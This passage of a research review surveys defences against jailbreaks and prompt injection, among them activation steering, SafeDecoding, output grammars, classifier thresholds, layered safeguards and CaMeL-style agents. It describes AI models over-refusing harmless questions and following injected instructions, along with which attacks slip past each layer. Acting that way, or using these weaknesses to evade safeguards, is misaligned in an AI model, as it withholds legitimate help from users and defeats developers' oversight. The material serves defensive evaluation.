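Sheng and colleagues state that none of the seven attack types appeared in training, and they checked that few test prompts shared much wording with the training prompts. But two prompts can use the same attack method in different words. The training data also included 1,000 prompts from a jailbreak collection, so AlphaSteer may have learned from attacks related to those in the test.

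A separate test was much less favourable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, trained AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B with different attack types left out. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and harmful each answer is instead of simply counting successes. Lower scores mean a stronger defence:

| Attack types in training | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR |
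|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 74.7% | 51.3% | 62.9% |
| GCG | 35.8% | 27.1% | 38.5% |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 1.9% | 24.4% | 37.5% |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 1.5% | 4.2% | 35.7% |
| All six tested types | 1.8% | 3.4% | 7.8% |

Adding an attack type to AlphaSteer's training data sharply lowered that type's score, but adding other types beforehand hardly changed it. For example, adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz lowered the score for PAIR by less than three points. Still, AlphaSteer trained on GCG alone reduced the scores of the other five types, which it had not seen, by 37% to 54%.

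The two studies used different models, training data and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Chen and colleagues also had a competing method to promote. But they controlled which attack types the defence learned from, so their test is better evidence about unseen attacks.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues simulate jailbreaks rather than using real ones. They start with plainly harmful requests, which the model already refuses, and change the activations directly to imitate the effect a successful jailbreak might have.

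One method searches for directions in activation space that, when added at an early layer, cause large and consistent changes at a later one. The directions must differ from each other, but the method doesn't specify what the changes should be. Many of the directions make the model comply with harmful requests. On average, 148 of 512 directions got Llama 3 8B to give a harmful answer to a given request, and 267 did so with Mistral 7B.

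The researchers then train a small neural network, f, that gives each activation a score. It learns to score refusals higher than everything else, which creates a kind of landscape with refusals on the high ground. During use, the system moves each activation uphill in 20 small steps:

h ← h + η × (slope of f at h)

The step size η is 0.1 for Qwen, so 20 steps move the activation by 2 units if the slope is 1 throughout, but by only 0.02 if the slope is 0.01. Training therefore makes the landscape flat around harmless activations, so that they barely move, and steep around simulated jailbreaks, so that they move further.

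Training alternates between an attack step, which searches for simulated jailbreaks where the landscape is still too flat to correct them, and a defence step, which makes the landscape steeper there. As training continued, the simulated activations overlapped more with those of real jailbreaks, and the defence improved. Without the search for difficult cases, the overlap barely grew and the defence plateaued at a worse level.

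A curved landscape can be flat at (3, 0) and steep at (9, 0), but AlphaSteer's linear map cannot reproduce this pattern. The difference mattered little for the attacks in the study, since replacing the network with a one-step linear map on Mistral raised the scores of five attacks by less than 1.5 points each. The choice of training examples probably matters more than the shape of the map.

The researchers tested the method on six attack types, none of which it had trained on. They also measured how often the models refused harmless questions from OR-Bench, which are deliberately close to the boundary with harmful ones:

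| Model | Attack score, no defence | Attack score, steered | Harmless questions refused, no defence | Harmless questions refused, steered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 23.3% |

These averages are about as good as those of an AlphaSteer trained on real jailbreaks, which is impressive for a defence that was not trained on any. The abstract describes attack success rates as "mostly below 5%", and ten of the 18 individual scores are below that level. However, the attacks played some part in development, because the researchers chose 20 steps after comparing settings on the same benchmark.

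The method has a considerable drawback for users. Mistral refused 12 times as many borderline questions as before, even though the training data included 500 similar questions from OR-Bench. AlphaSteer did slightly worse, and with it the three models refused 24% to 26% of these questions. The effect on ordinary questions was smaller, and scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge and maths fell by at most four points.

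Attackers who knew about the steering did better. When Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes against the steered Mistral model, the score rose from 7.1% to 12.6%. It reached 15.5% when the attacker also had access to the landscape and searched it for flat areas. Both figures are far below the undefended model's 63.3%, but neither experiment included fluent attacks adapted to the defence.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may not reach the activations that Base64 and ciphers produce. None of the six attack types they test relies on encoding, so they left out a type they had reason to expect would be difficult.

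### Whether steering has the same effect on new prompts

Steering can fail even when a system detects an attack and chooses the right direction, because the same vector can affect different prompts differently. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) examined the effects on individual examples and found that some behaviours could not be steered at all, and that for some prompts a vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

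Part of the problem was that the vectors had picked up irrelevant patterns. The tests asked models to choose between answers such as "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No", and a vector could make one of those tokens more likely regardless of what the token meant. Balancing the training data did not fix this. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering worked about as well on a given behaviour in Llama 2 7B as in Qwen 14B, which suggests that switching models would not have helped much.

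Vectors also had weaker effects when Tan and colleagues added new instructions to the prompt, and they carried over best when the model already tended to behave as intended. This is worrying for a defence, since a jailbreak is by definition a prompt on which the model no longer tends to refuse. But the evidence is indirect, because the study covered many behaviours and did not test refusal vectors against jailbreaks.

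Refusal may be easier to steer than most behaviours. Arditi and colleagues induced it in every model they tested, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the refusal direction carries over between languages. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, applying the vector to every prompt stopped nearly all jailbreaks, including cipher attacks. The harder problem for refusal seems to be deciding when to steer.

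### Training the change into the weights

Developers can also train the model to produce the right activations by itself, as in Activation Consistency Training. This method changes the model's weights, so it is not an inference-time control. It adds no computation when the model runs, but adjusting it requires retraining, whereas developers can change the strength of steering immediately.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied the method to five models that reason before answering. They paired about 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them. Both prompts in a pair end with the same few tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. Training minimises the squared distance between the two prompts' activations at those tokens.

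Suppose a plain request produces an activation of (4, 4) and its jailbreak version produces (5, 1). The loss for this pair is:

(5 − 4)² + (1 − 4)² = 10

As the loss falls, the jailbreak's activation moves towards (4, 4), and the model should refuse the jailbreak as it already refuses the plain request. The researchers added harmless prompts to the training data to limit side effects.

Researchers compared activation training with training the model to respond to a jailbreak version of a request with the same reasoning and answer it gives to the plain request. Both methods worked against fixed jailbreaks. The researchers then trained another language model to attack each defended model. This attacker succeeded nearly every time against undefended models but almost never against three of the five models with activation training. Training on reasoning and answers was less reliable.

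Testing prompt injection defenses only against fixed attacks can be misleading. In one fixed test on GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4% of attacks succeeded after training on answers, compared with 29.6% after activation training. Against the trained attacker, activation training did better, with 37.0% of attacks succeeding, compared with 57.4% for training on answers.

These tests provide little evidence about how the method handles completely new attack types. The jailbreaks used in training came from PAIR, and the trained jailbreak attacker also started with PAIR-style examples. The researchers say the method may need new data for very different settings, and they did not test attackers with direct access to the model's internals.

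Shah and colleagues also derived a new steering direction by subtracting the original model's average activations from those of the trained model. Adding it to the original Qwen3-8B's activations made the model refuse jailbreaks without retraining. False refusals stayed near zero up to a strength of 5, but protection at that strength was only partial. At a strength of 10, the model refused almost all jailbreaks but also about 21% of harmless prompts.

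### Making refusals more likely, token by token

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, is a control on token choice. It relies on the observation that refusal words often remain among the likely choices even when a jailbreak succeeds. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests, then runs both versions for the first few tokens of an answer. SafeDecoding considers tokens that both versions rank highly and combines their probabilities:

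new score = original + α × (safety-tuned − original)

The scores are then scaled to add up to 1. If α is 1, the result matches the safety-tuned model, and a larger α exaggerates the difference between the two. Here is what happens to a jailbroken request when α is 1.5:

| First word | Original | Safety-tuned | New score | After scaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 21% |
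| "Sorry" | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 79% |

After the first few tokens, the original model generates the rest of the answer alone, which limits the extra computation and the effect on the quality of ordinary answers. An opening such as "Sorry" usually leads to a full refusal because the model tends to continue its own text plausibly. Some jailbreaks exploit the same tendency.

SafeDecoding can stop a new attack if the safety-tuned model is still more likely to refuse. If the attack uses a cipher that the safety tuning didn't cover, the original and safety-tuned models may both give "Sure" a probability of 0.80. The difference is then zero, so SafeDecoding gives no protection at any value of α. An attack can also get past it by making the model begin with harmless text and produce the harmful material later. If the safety tuning made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions, a large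 α makes that worse.

### Permitting only listed forms

Grammar-constrained decoding is much stricter. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output. At each step, the software works out which tokens could continue a permitted output and sets the probability of all others to zero.

A shop might use a model to sort customers' messages and permit only three outputs: "refund", "exchange" and "other". A jailbreak might lead the model to assign a 97% probability to the start of a harmful answer, 2% to "refund" and 1% to "exchange". The software removes the harmful option and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the model outputs "refund" two-thirds of the time and "exchange" one-third.

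Restricting token choice works against any attack, including unseen types, because the software doesn't have to recognise attacks. It checks the output against a fixed list that the prompt cannot change. This guarantee assumes that the software has no errors and that users cannot write the grammar. A user who controlled the grammar could make the model begin its response by agreeing to help.

Restricting token choice guarantees only the form of the output, so an attacker can still influence which permitted output the model picks. For example, a customer could use prompt injection to get an undeserved refund. Short answers can also reveal information over many requests, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

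Restricting the output format can weaken the model's own safeguards. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that making a model answer with a single letter suppresses refusal on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. If the grammar permits only the letters A to D, the model has no way to refuse. Developers should therefore include an option such as "decline", although the model may not choose it.

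The approach stops working for free text. Suppose the shop adds a field in which the model explains its decision in up to 500 characters. The grammar can enforce the length and punctuation, but instructions for making a weapon can satisfy the same rules as an explanation of a refund. Banning particular words wouldn't solve this, because the model could use synonyms or a code. A grammar that permitted only harmless explanations would have to define what counts as harmless, which is the problem classifiers and probes already struggle with.

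A grammar offers little protection for a general assistant because nearly the whole answer is free text. It is much more useful for narrow tasks, such as sorting messages or choosing from a short list of actions. If a product for such a task needs one free-text field, the developer can keep that field short and run a classifier on it alone.

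## Setting thresholds and combining layers

Developers usually set a threshold by limiting false positives and then catching as many known attacks as possible within that limit, as Sharma and colleagues did. Among other limits, they allowed their classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

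### Thresholds chosen on known attacks

Suppose a detector gives harmless exchanges an average score of 0, known attacks 5 and a new attack type 3. In each group, the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Three possible thresholds would give these error rates:

| Threshold | Harmless exchanges flagged | Known attacks missed | New attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.3 | 0.05% | 4% | 62% |
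| 2.7 | 0.35% | 1% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16% |

A developer with only known attacks to test on would probably choose a threshold of 3.3. Lowering it to 2.0 would catch another 4% of those attacks but flag 47 times as many harmless exchanges. The same change would catch another 46% of the new attacks, but the developer has no examples of them and so cannot measure this benefit. If the new attacks scored 0 on average, as harmless text does, even a threshold of 2.0 would miss 98% of them.

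A threshold may also be wrong for unfamiliar kinds of harmless text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* set a probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that setting, the probe flagged 26% of a set of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and none of 300 jailbreaks optimised to evade it. The highest score among those jailbreaks was −10.5 and the threshold was −5.2, so catching even one would have required a much lower threshold, which would probably have flagged more of the harmless counterparts.

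### Why most flags are false

Serious attempts to misuse a model are probably a tiny share of its traffic, so even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, ten are harmful, and its classifier catches nine of them. If the classifier flags 0.05% of all exchanges, it stops 5,000 a day, of which 4,991 are harmless. If it flags 0.38%, it stops 38,000 a day, and only about one flag in 4,200 is correct.

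Anthropic reported rates of 0.38% and 0.05% for its first and second generations of Constitutional Classifiers, but they measure slightly different things. The 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues is the increase in refusals after they added classifiers to a model that already refused some requests. It represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues is the share of requests their system flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic. Their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic, so the new design probably explains only a small part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

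An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users get flagged. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false positives on chemistry questions, so the classifier might flag a chemistry student often while never flagging most users. Because harmless specialists can be flagged many times, repeated flags are weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem.

Blocking may still be worthwhile when most flags are false. Let p be the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful exchange and F the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is worth it when:

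p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, blocking a flagged output is worthwhile on average when the chance that the flag is correct exceeds about 0.1%. In the example above, this justifies blocking the 5,000 flags, of which 0.18% are correct, but not the 38,000 flags, of which 0.024% are correct. A developer can change this result by making false alarms less harmful.

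### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. If this made a false alarm a fifth as harmful, the break-even probability in the example would fall to 0.02%, and blocking all 38,000 exchanges would be worthwhile.

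Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin (the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block) than any of its earlier models, so that the classifiers would still block imperfect attacks. Suppose dangerous requests normally score above 0.8 and the system blocks everything above 0.4. An attack that lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.9 to 0.6 still fails, while one that lowers a borderline request's score from 0.5 to 0.3 succeeds but probably gets a harmless answer. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 so far was of this minor kind, including one that led it to retrain a classifier.

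A margin helps only against attacks that lower the score slightly. If a disguise lowered a dangerous request's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the request would get past any margin that users are likely to tolerate.

Users noticed false positives immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. According to Silicon Canals, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

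A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave Fable 5 a set of 120 academic multiple-choice questions, and its classifiers blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, which is much closer to the danger Anthropic was worried about. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. This was an informal test with small samples, but it suggests the classifiers were reacting to the subject more than to the risk.

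Anthropic drew sharper criticism for planning to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. After a day of complaints, it agreed to openly switch those users to Opus 4.8 instead.

Even a disclosed switch between models can cause problems for researchers who test them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the customer had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

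Biology had the strictest limits. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026, it announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

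Raising the threshold could have produced a similar reduction, but it would also have let more attacks through. Better training can avoid this tradeoff. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or hurt people). It did not publish a miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether new attacks became easier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

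### When a second layer helps

A developer can also catch more attacks by adding another layer. If two layers judge the same input and either can block it, an attack gets through only when both miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), together they miss 1%. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second layer still cuts the miss rate by almost half, but a developer who assumed independence would have expected a tenfold cut.

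Two layers can have correlated errors even if they work in completely different ways, because some attacks are harder for both. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each layer misses 3% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 73% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 5.4% of attacks get past both layers. If a new attack type is always hard, 53% of its attacks get past both.

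Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured correlated errors in systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test included 560 actions that the systems should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Pairing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

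Combining one of these judges with 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and the judge together missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. Rules that match only the text of an action seem to fail on different cases from a language model used to interpret it.

A layer also has to be accurate enough. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of actions involving cloud computing, which they did not target. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate by about a fifth but did not improve a system with three judges, because the judges already caught those actions. None of the attacks were adapted to the defences, and someone who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them.

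False alarms also accumulate across layers. If either of two layers can block an exchange and each flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, together they flag up to 0.2%. To get back to 0.1%, the developer has to raise the thresholds, which makes each layer miss more attacks.

Another option is to average the scores. When the probe in Anthropic's production system sends an exchange to the text classifier, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If both logits are 2, the result is 2. If the probe's is 4 and the classifier's is −3, the result is 0.85. Averaging can therefore catch an attack that both layers score as slightly suspicious, but it may let through a new attack that only one of them detects.

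### Testing the whole stack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) shows how much a layer's apparent value can depend on the attack. The researchers protected Vicuna 7B with seven safeguards, including a perplexity filter, two probes, a guard classifier and a version of SmoothLLM. They tried to make the model answer 100 harmful requests, repeating the experiment three times.

One attack searched for effective combinations of ready-made sentences to place before the request. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards and 3% of the time against the guard classifier. The SmoothLLM version reduced its success rate to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. A developer who ran only this test might reasonably have kept the guard and dropped the other six safeguards.

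The other attack used a language model to rewrite the request itself. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguards and 19% of the time against the guard, so the guard lowered its success rate by only three percentage points. The first attack typically tried 720 candidate prompts per request, while the second tried 24. The second still did better against the guard, and might have done better still with more attempts. Having fewer attempts may explain why it did worse against the other safeguards.

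The researchers also found that they couldn't predict how well the whole system would perform by testing its parts separately. They left out the guard, which blocked nearly everything in the first attack, and separately tested the other six safeguards, counting the requests that got past each one. These counts suggested that 47% of requests would get past all six, but 57% did when the researchers attacked the six together. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so the other five added fairly little.

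Combining the safeguards also caused unexpected refusals. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. The full set of seven refused 83%, compared with the 60% expected from the refusals each safeguard caused on its own. Two of the seven change what the model reads, one by adding instructions and the other by altering the prompt, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

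The harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, and Vicuna is an old, weakly protected model, so these rates are probably much worse than those of a commercial system. But any developer whose layers alter the prompt could have the same problem, and would find it only by testing the complete system.

### Limits that don't depend on recognising an attack

All these layers can fail on a new attack because they have to detect it to stop it. When the guarded model is an agent with tools such as email or a calendar, a developer can also restrict what the agent can do. An agent that summarises web pages and has no email tool cannot send an email, whatever instructions a page contains.

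*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule for agents that need more tools. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One way to enforce this is to make the agent choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss, so a hostile calendar entry can't add another action.

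CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this further by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it as a refinement of an earlier design with two language models. For the schedule request, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the calendar, and writes a short program to carry it out.
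2. Ordinary software runs the program and retrieves the calendar.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, turns the calendar entries into readable text.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks this before any sensitive action, such as sending the email.

Suppose a calendar entry contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that looks up passwords. This protection works even if the attack's wording is completely new.

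The last step matters when untrusted text supplies something more important than the body of a message, such as the recipient's address. If the user asks the agent to find the boss's address in an old email and send the schedule there, an attacker could have put their own address in that email. The program would run as planned and send the schedule to the attacker. A rule against sending private data to an address from an untrusted source would prevent this.

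The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, and it assumes that the software and its rules are correct. It doesn't cover everything the agent writes, so a hostile calendar entry could still change the text of the email to the boss.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this leaves. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that an injection can cause real harm only by leaking private data or triggering an ability the agent was not given. But *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that untrusted data can also distort an agent's judgement without giving it a command. For example, a seller could write a misleading product description that leads a shopping agent to recommend the wrong product. The user would lose money even though the agent leaked no private data and used only the abilities it was given.

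The main drawback is reduced flexibility. An agent that has to plan before it reads can't easily carry out a request such as "do whatever my manager asks in her latest email", because the necessary actions depend on the email. Asking the user to approve each new action would restore some flexibility, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

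These restrictions are also much less useful against jailbreaks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A developer can still withhold dangerous tools from that user, but the model doesn't need a tool to write a harmful answer.

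## Testing on attack types left out of training

Developers can't test a defence on attacks that don't exist yet, so they can instead build it without using one existing attack type, then measure how many attacks of that type get through. This is called a held-out family test.

### Running the test

1. Sort the attacks by method. Role play and encoding are separate types, whatever the harmful requests are about.
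2. Remove every example of one type from the training data and from the data for choosing layers, settings and thresholds.
3. Train the detector again from the start and choose its threshold using the remaining types.
4. Measure how often it misses the type left out, and how often it flags harmless text written in the same form.
5. Put that type back, remove another, and repeat until every type has had a turn.
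6. Report the miss rate for each type, including the worst, as well as the mean.

Dividing attacks into types takes judgement. If Base64 and hexadecimal count as separate types, a detector trained on one may easily catch the other, and the test will then overstate how well the detector handles unseen types. Grouping both as encoding is safer. An attack that combines encoding with role play should be left out of training whenever either type is. The developer also has to remove anything else designed for the omitted type, such as a decoding step or an example in a guard's instructions.

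The results for an imaginary detector might look like this:

| Attack type | Miss rate with the type in training | Miss rate with the type left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role play | 1% | 4% |
| Optimised suffixes | 1% | 2% |
| Translation | 2% | 9% |
| Requests split over several turns | 5% | 35% |
| Encoding | 3% | 70% |
| **Mean** | **2.4%** | **24%** |

A random split would give the results in the middle column, because it puts some prompts of every attack type in the training data. The mean of 24% is a reasonable guess for a new type only if that type is about as difficult as these five are on average. The worst result matters more than the mean, since attackers choose their methods.

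Each round trains a different detector, and the deployed detector will be trained on all five types. The test therefore measures how well the developer's method of building detectors works on a new type, not the exact miss rate of the deployed detector. The set of attacks is fixed, so the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defence. Retraining is quick for a probe but expensive for a large guard classifier, so a developer on a small budget could run rounds for only the two or three types that differ most from the rest.

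### Leaving out a dataset instead

Leaving out a whole dataset takes less work than sorting prompts by attack method, because public prompts already come grouped by source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with linear probes on four open models. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and the attacks ranged from jailbreaks to instructions hidden in emails. On Llama 3.1 8B, a random split gave an AUC of 99.6%, but leaving out each dataset in turn gave 91.2%. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

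Even the lower figures may be slightly optimistic, because Fomin chose layers for the models by their accuracy on the left-out datasets. Choosing a threshold raises a similar problem, because the best one ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets, and a developer facing a new attack wouldn't know which to use. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99.5% of attempts to extract a password when its training data included other examples from the same dataset, but only 79% when that dataset was left out.

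One likely reason for the drop is that 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A probe could therefore often classify a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier, trained on the same activations, identified the dataset 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved that this caused the drop. Seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on the datasets it was trained on improved the results by at most 0.7 points.

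Leaving out a dataset does not necessarily leave out an attack type, though. When Fomin left out AdvBench, the probe still trained on HarmBench, which also consists of harmful requests with little or no disguise. Accuracy on these requests was 71% when one dataset was left out at a time and 45% when both were left out. For jailbreaks, leaving out the whole category made almost no difference (71% and 70%), but the probe may still have trained on some because several mixed datasets outside that category also contained them.

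Results can also vary widely within one attack type. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Both datasets contain plain harmful requests, so a developer's conclusion about that type would have depended heavily on which one they had. It is therefore worth collecting each attack type from at least two sources. Results also depend on the guarded model. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, while probes on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

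Text classifiers have the same difficulty with new sources. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, first mixed nine sources of prompts and split them at random. They then trained on four of the sources and tested on the other five. The table shows four of their classifiers. The last column follows approximately from the precision and recall they report:

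| Classifier | Attacks caught, random split | Attacks caught, new sources | Harmless prompts flagged, new sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LightGBM (decision trees using word frequencies) | 95.9% | 26.0% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (small language model) | 95.5% | 47.9% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B (larger language model) | 97.1% | 66.5% | 22% |
| Mamba 130M (small language model of a different design) | 95.6% | 97.5% | 41% |

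LightGBM, which needs the least compute of the four to run, missed almost three-quarters of the attacks from new sources. The others caught more, but they also flagged more harmless prompts, so part of their advantage may come from flagging unfamiliar text of any kind. The F1 scores barely reflect these false positives because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 98.5%, slightly better than Mamba's 98.1%. Mamba may also have trained on versions of the test prompts, because its training data included obfuscated prompts and the researchers made their obfuscated dataset from all nine sources.

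This test also reversed the usual order of difficulty, because the training sources were mostly jailbreaks, while the new ones included the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. A classifier that had learned to recognize the elaborate wording of jailbreaks could easily miss a plain request. Missing one is a real weakness, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new method of disguise.

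The failures would be especially damaging in a cascade, which passes a prompt to a second model only when the first is unsure. Majhi and colleagues built one with LightGBM as the first stage and Mamba as the second. LightGBM confidently labelled 72% of the attacks from new sources as harmless, so those attacks never reached Mamba, and the cascade recovered only 397 of the 3,196 attacks. A cascade therefore cannot rely on its first stage to give low-confidence predictions for attack types missing from its training data.

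### Testing a guard that someone else trained

A developer who downloads a finished guard can't remove an attack type from its training data, and may not know what the data contained. One alternative is to test the guard on newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as part of someone's work in business or research.

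The highest-scoring guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because 38% of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through would score much higher on the published set, even if it caught the same share of attacks in both.

Young's totals make it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set:

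| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy is real, but almost all of Llama Guard's 26-point drop came from the different mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Young suggests that Granite Guardian might be a better choice for new attacks because its accuracy fell least. But Qwen3Guard caught far more of the published attacks, and Granite Guardian correctly identified only about half the harmful prompts in either set, so its small drop is not much of an advantage.

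Qwen3Guard's result may be due to training on some of the published prompts or to learning their style. Young acknowledges that the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The new prompts were also less obviously harmful, which may have contributed. In one example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to access a company's database, which a guard could reasonably treat as an ordinary question. Young also designed the prompts around methods that seemed likely to work, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but are not a random sample of future attacks.

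### Whether the types left out are really new

A detector can do well on an attack type absent from its training data because its designers prepared for that type in some other way. Reflex-Guard, a small detector published in August 2026, is an example. It converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and passes them to a simple classifier. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (*Reflex-Guard*, 2026) trained it without three attack types and then tested it on those types. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught all 60 prompts with GCG-style suffixes, all 100 in Base64, and none of the 60 from DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and hides it in an innocent-looking structure.

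Reflex-Guard's classifier was not trained on Base64 prompts, but an earlier step in the system detects Base64 and decodes it before the classifier runs. Reflex-Guard caught all of the Base64 prompts with this step and only 7% without it. The perfect score shows that the decoder works, but a different encoding might have got through.

The suffix prompts were probably an easy test. They add noise to a harmful request but leave it readable, so a classifier that recognises harmful requests has a good chance of catching them. DrAttack hides the request, and the classifier failed completely on it. The preprocessing step also checked for signs of suffixes and DrAttack, so the system's designers already knew about all three attack types.

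Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 DrAttack prompts without flagging any of 2,000 harmless ones. They chose this threshold after seeing the DrAttack scores, so DrAttack no longer serves as a held-out test. The result also conflicts with their other figures. They report that most DrAttack scores fell between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. Their reported accuracy at a threshold of 0.25 implies that the classifier had already flagged about 100 of the harmless prompts, and lowering the threshold cannot reduce that number.

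A similar question arises when the attack types in a test resemble each other. AdvGuard, published in October 2026, detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. It links each query to the most similar earlier query from the same user. Once a group reaches 30 linked queries, the system checks whether it is unusually large and closely connected, and a neural network then judges the group's structure. A separate classifier checks individual queries from the start.

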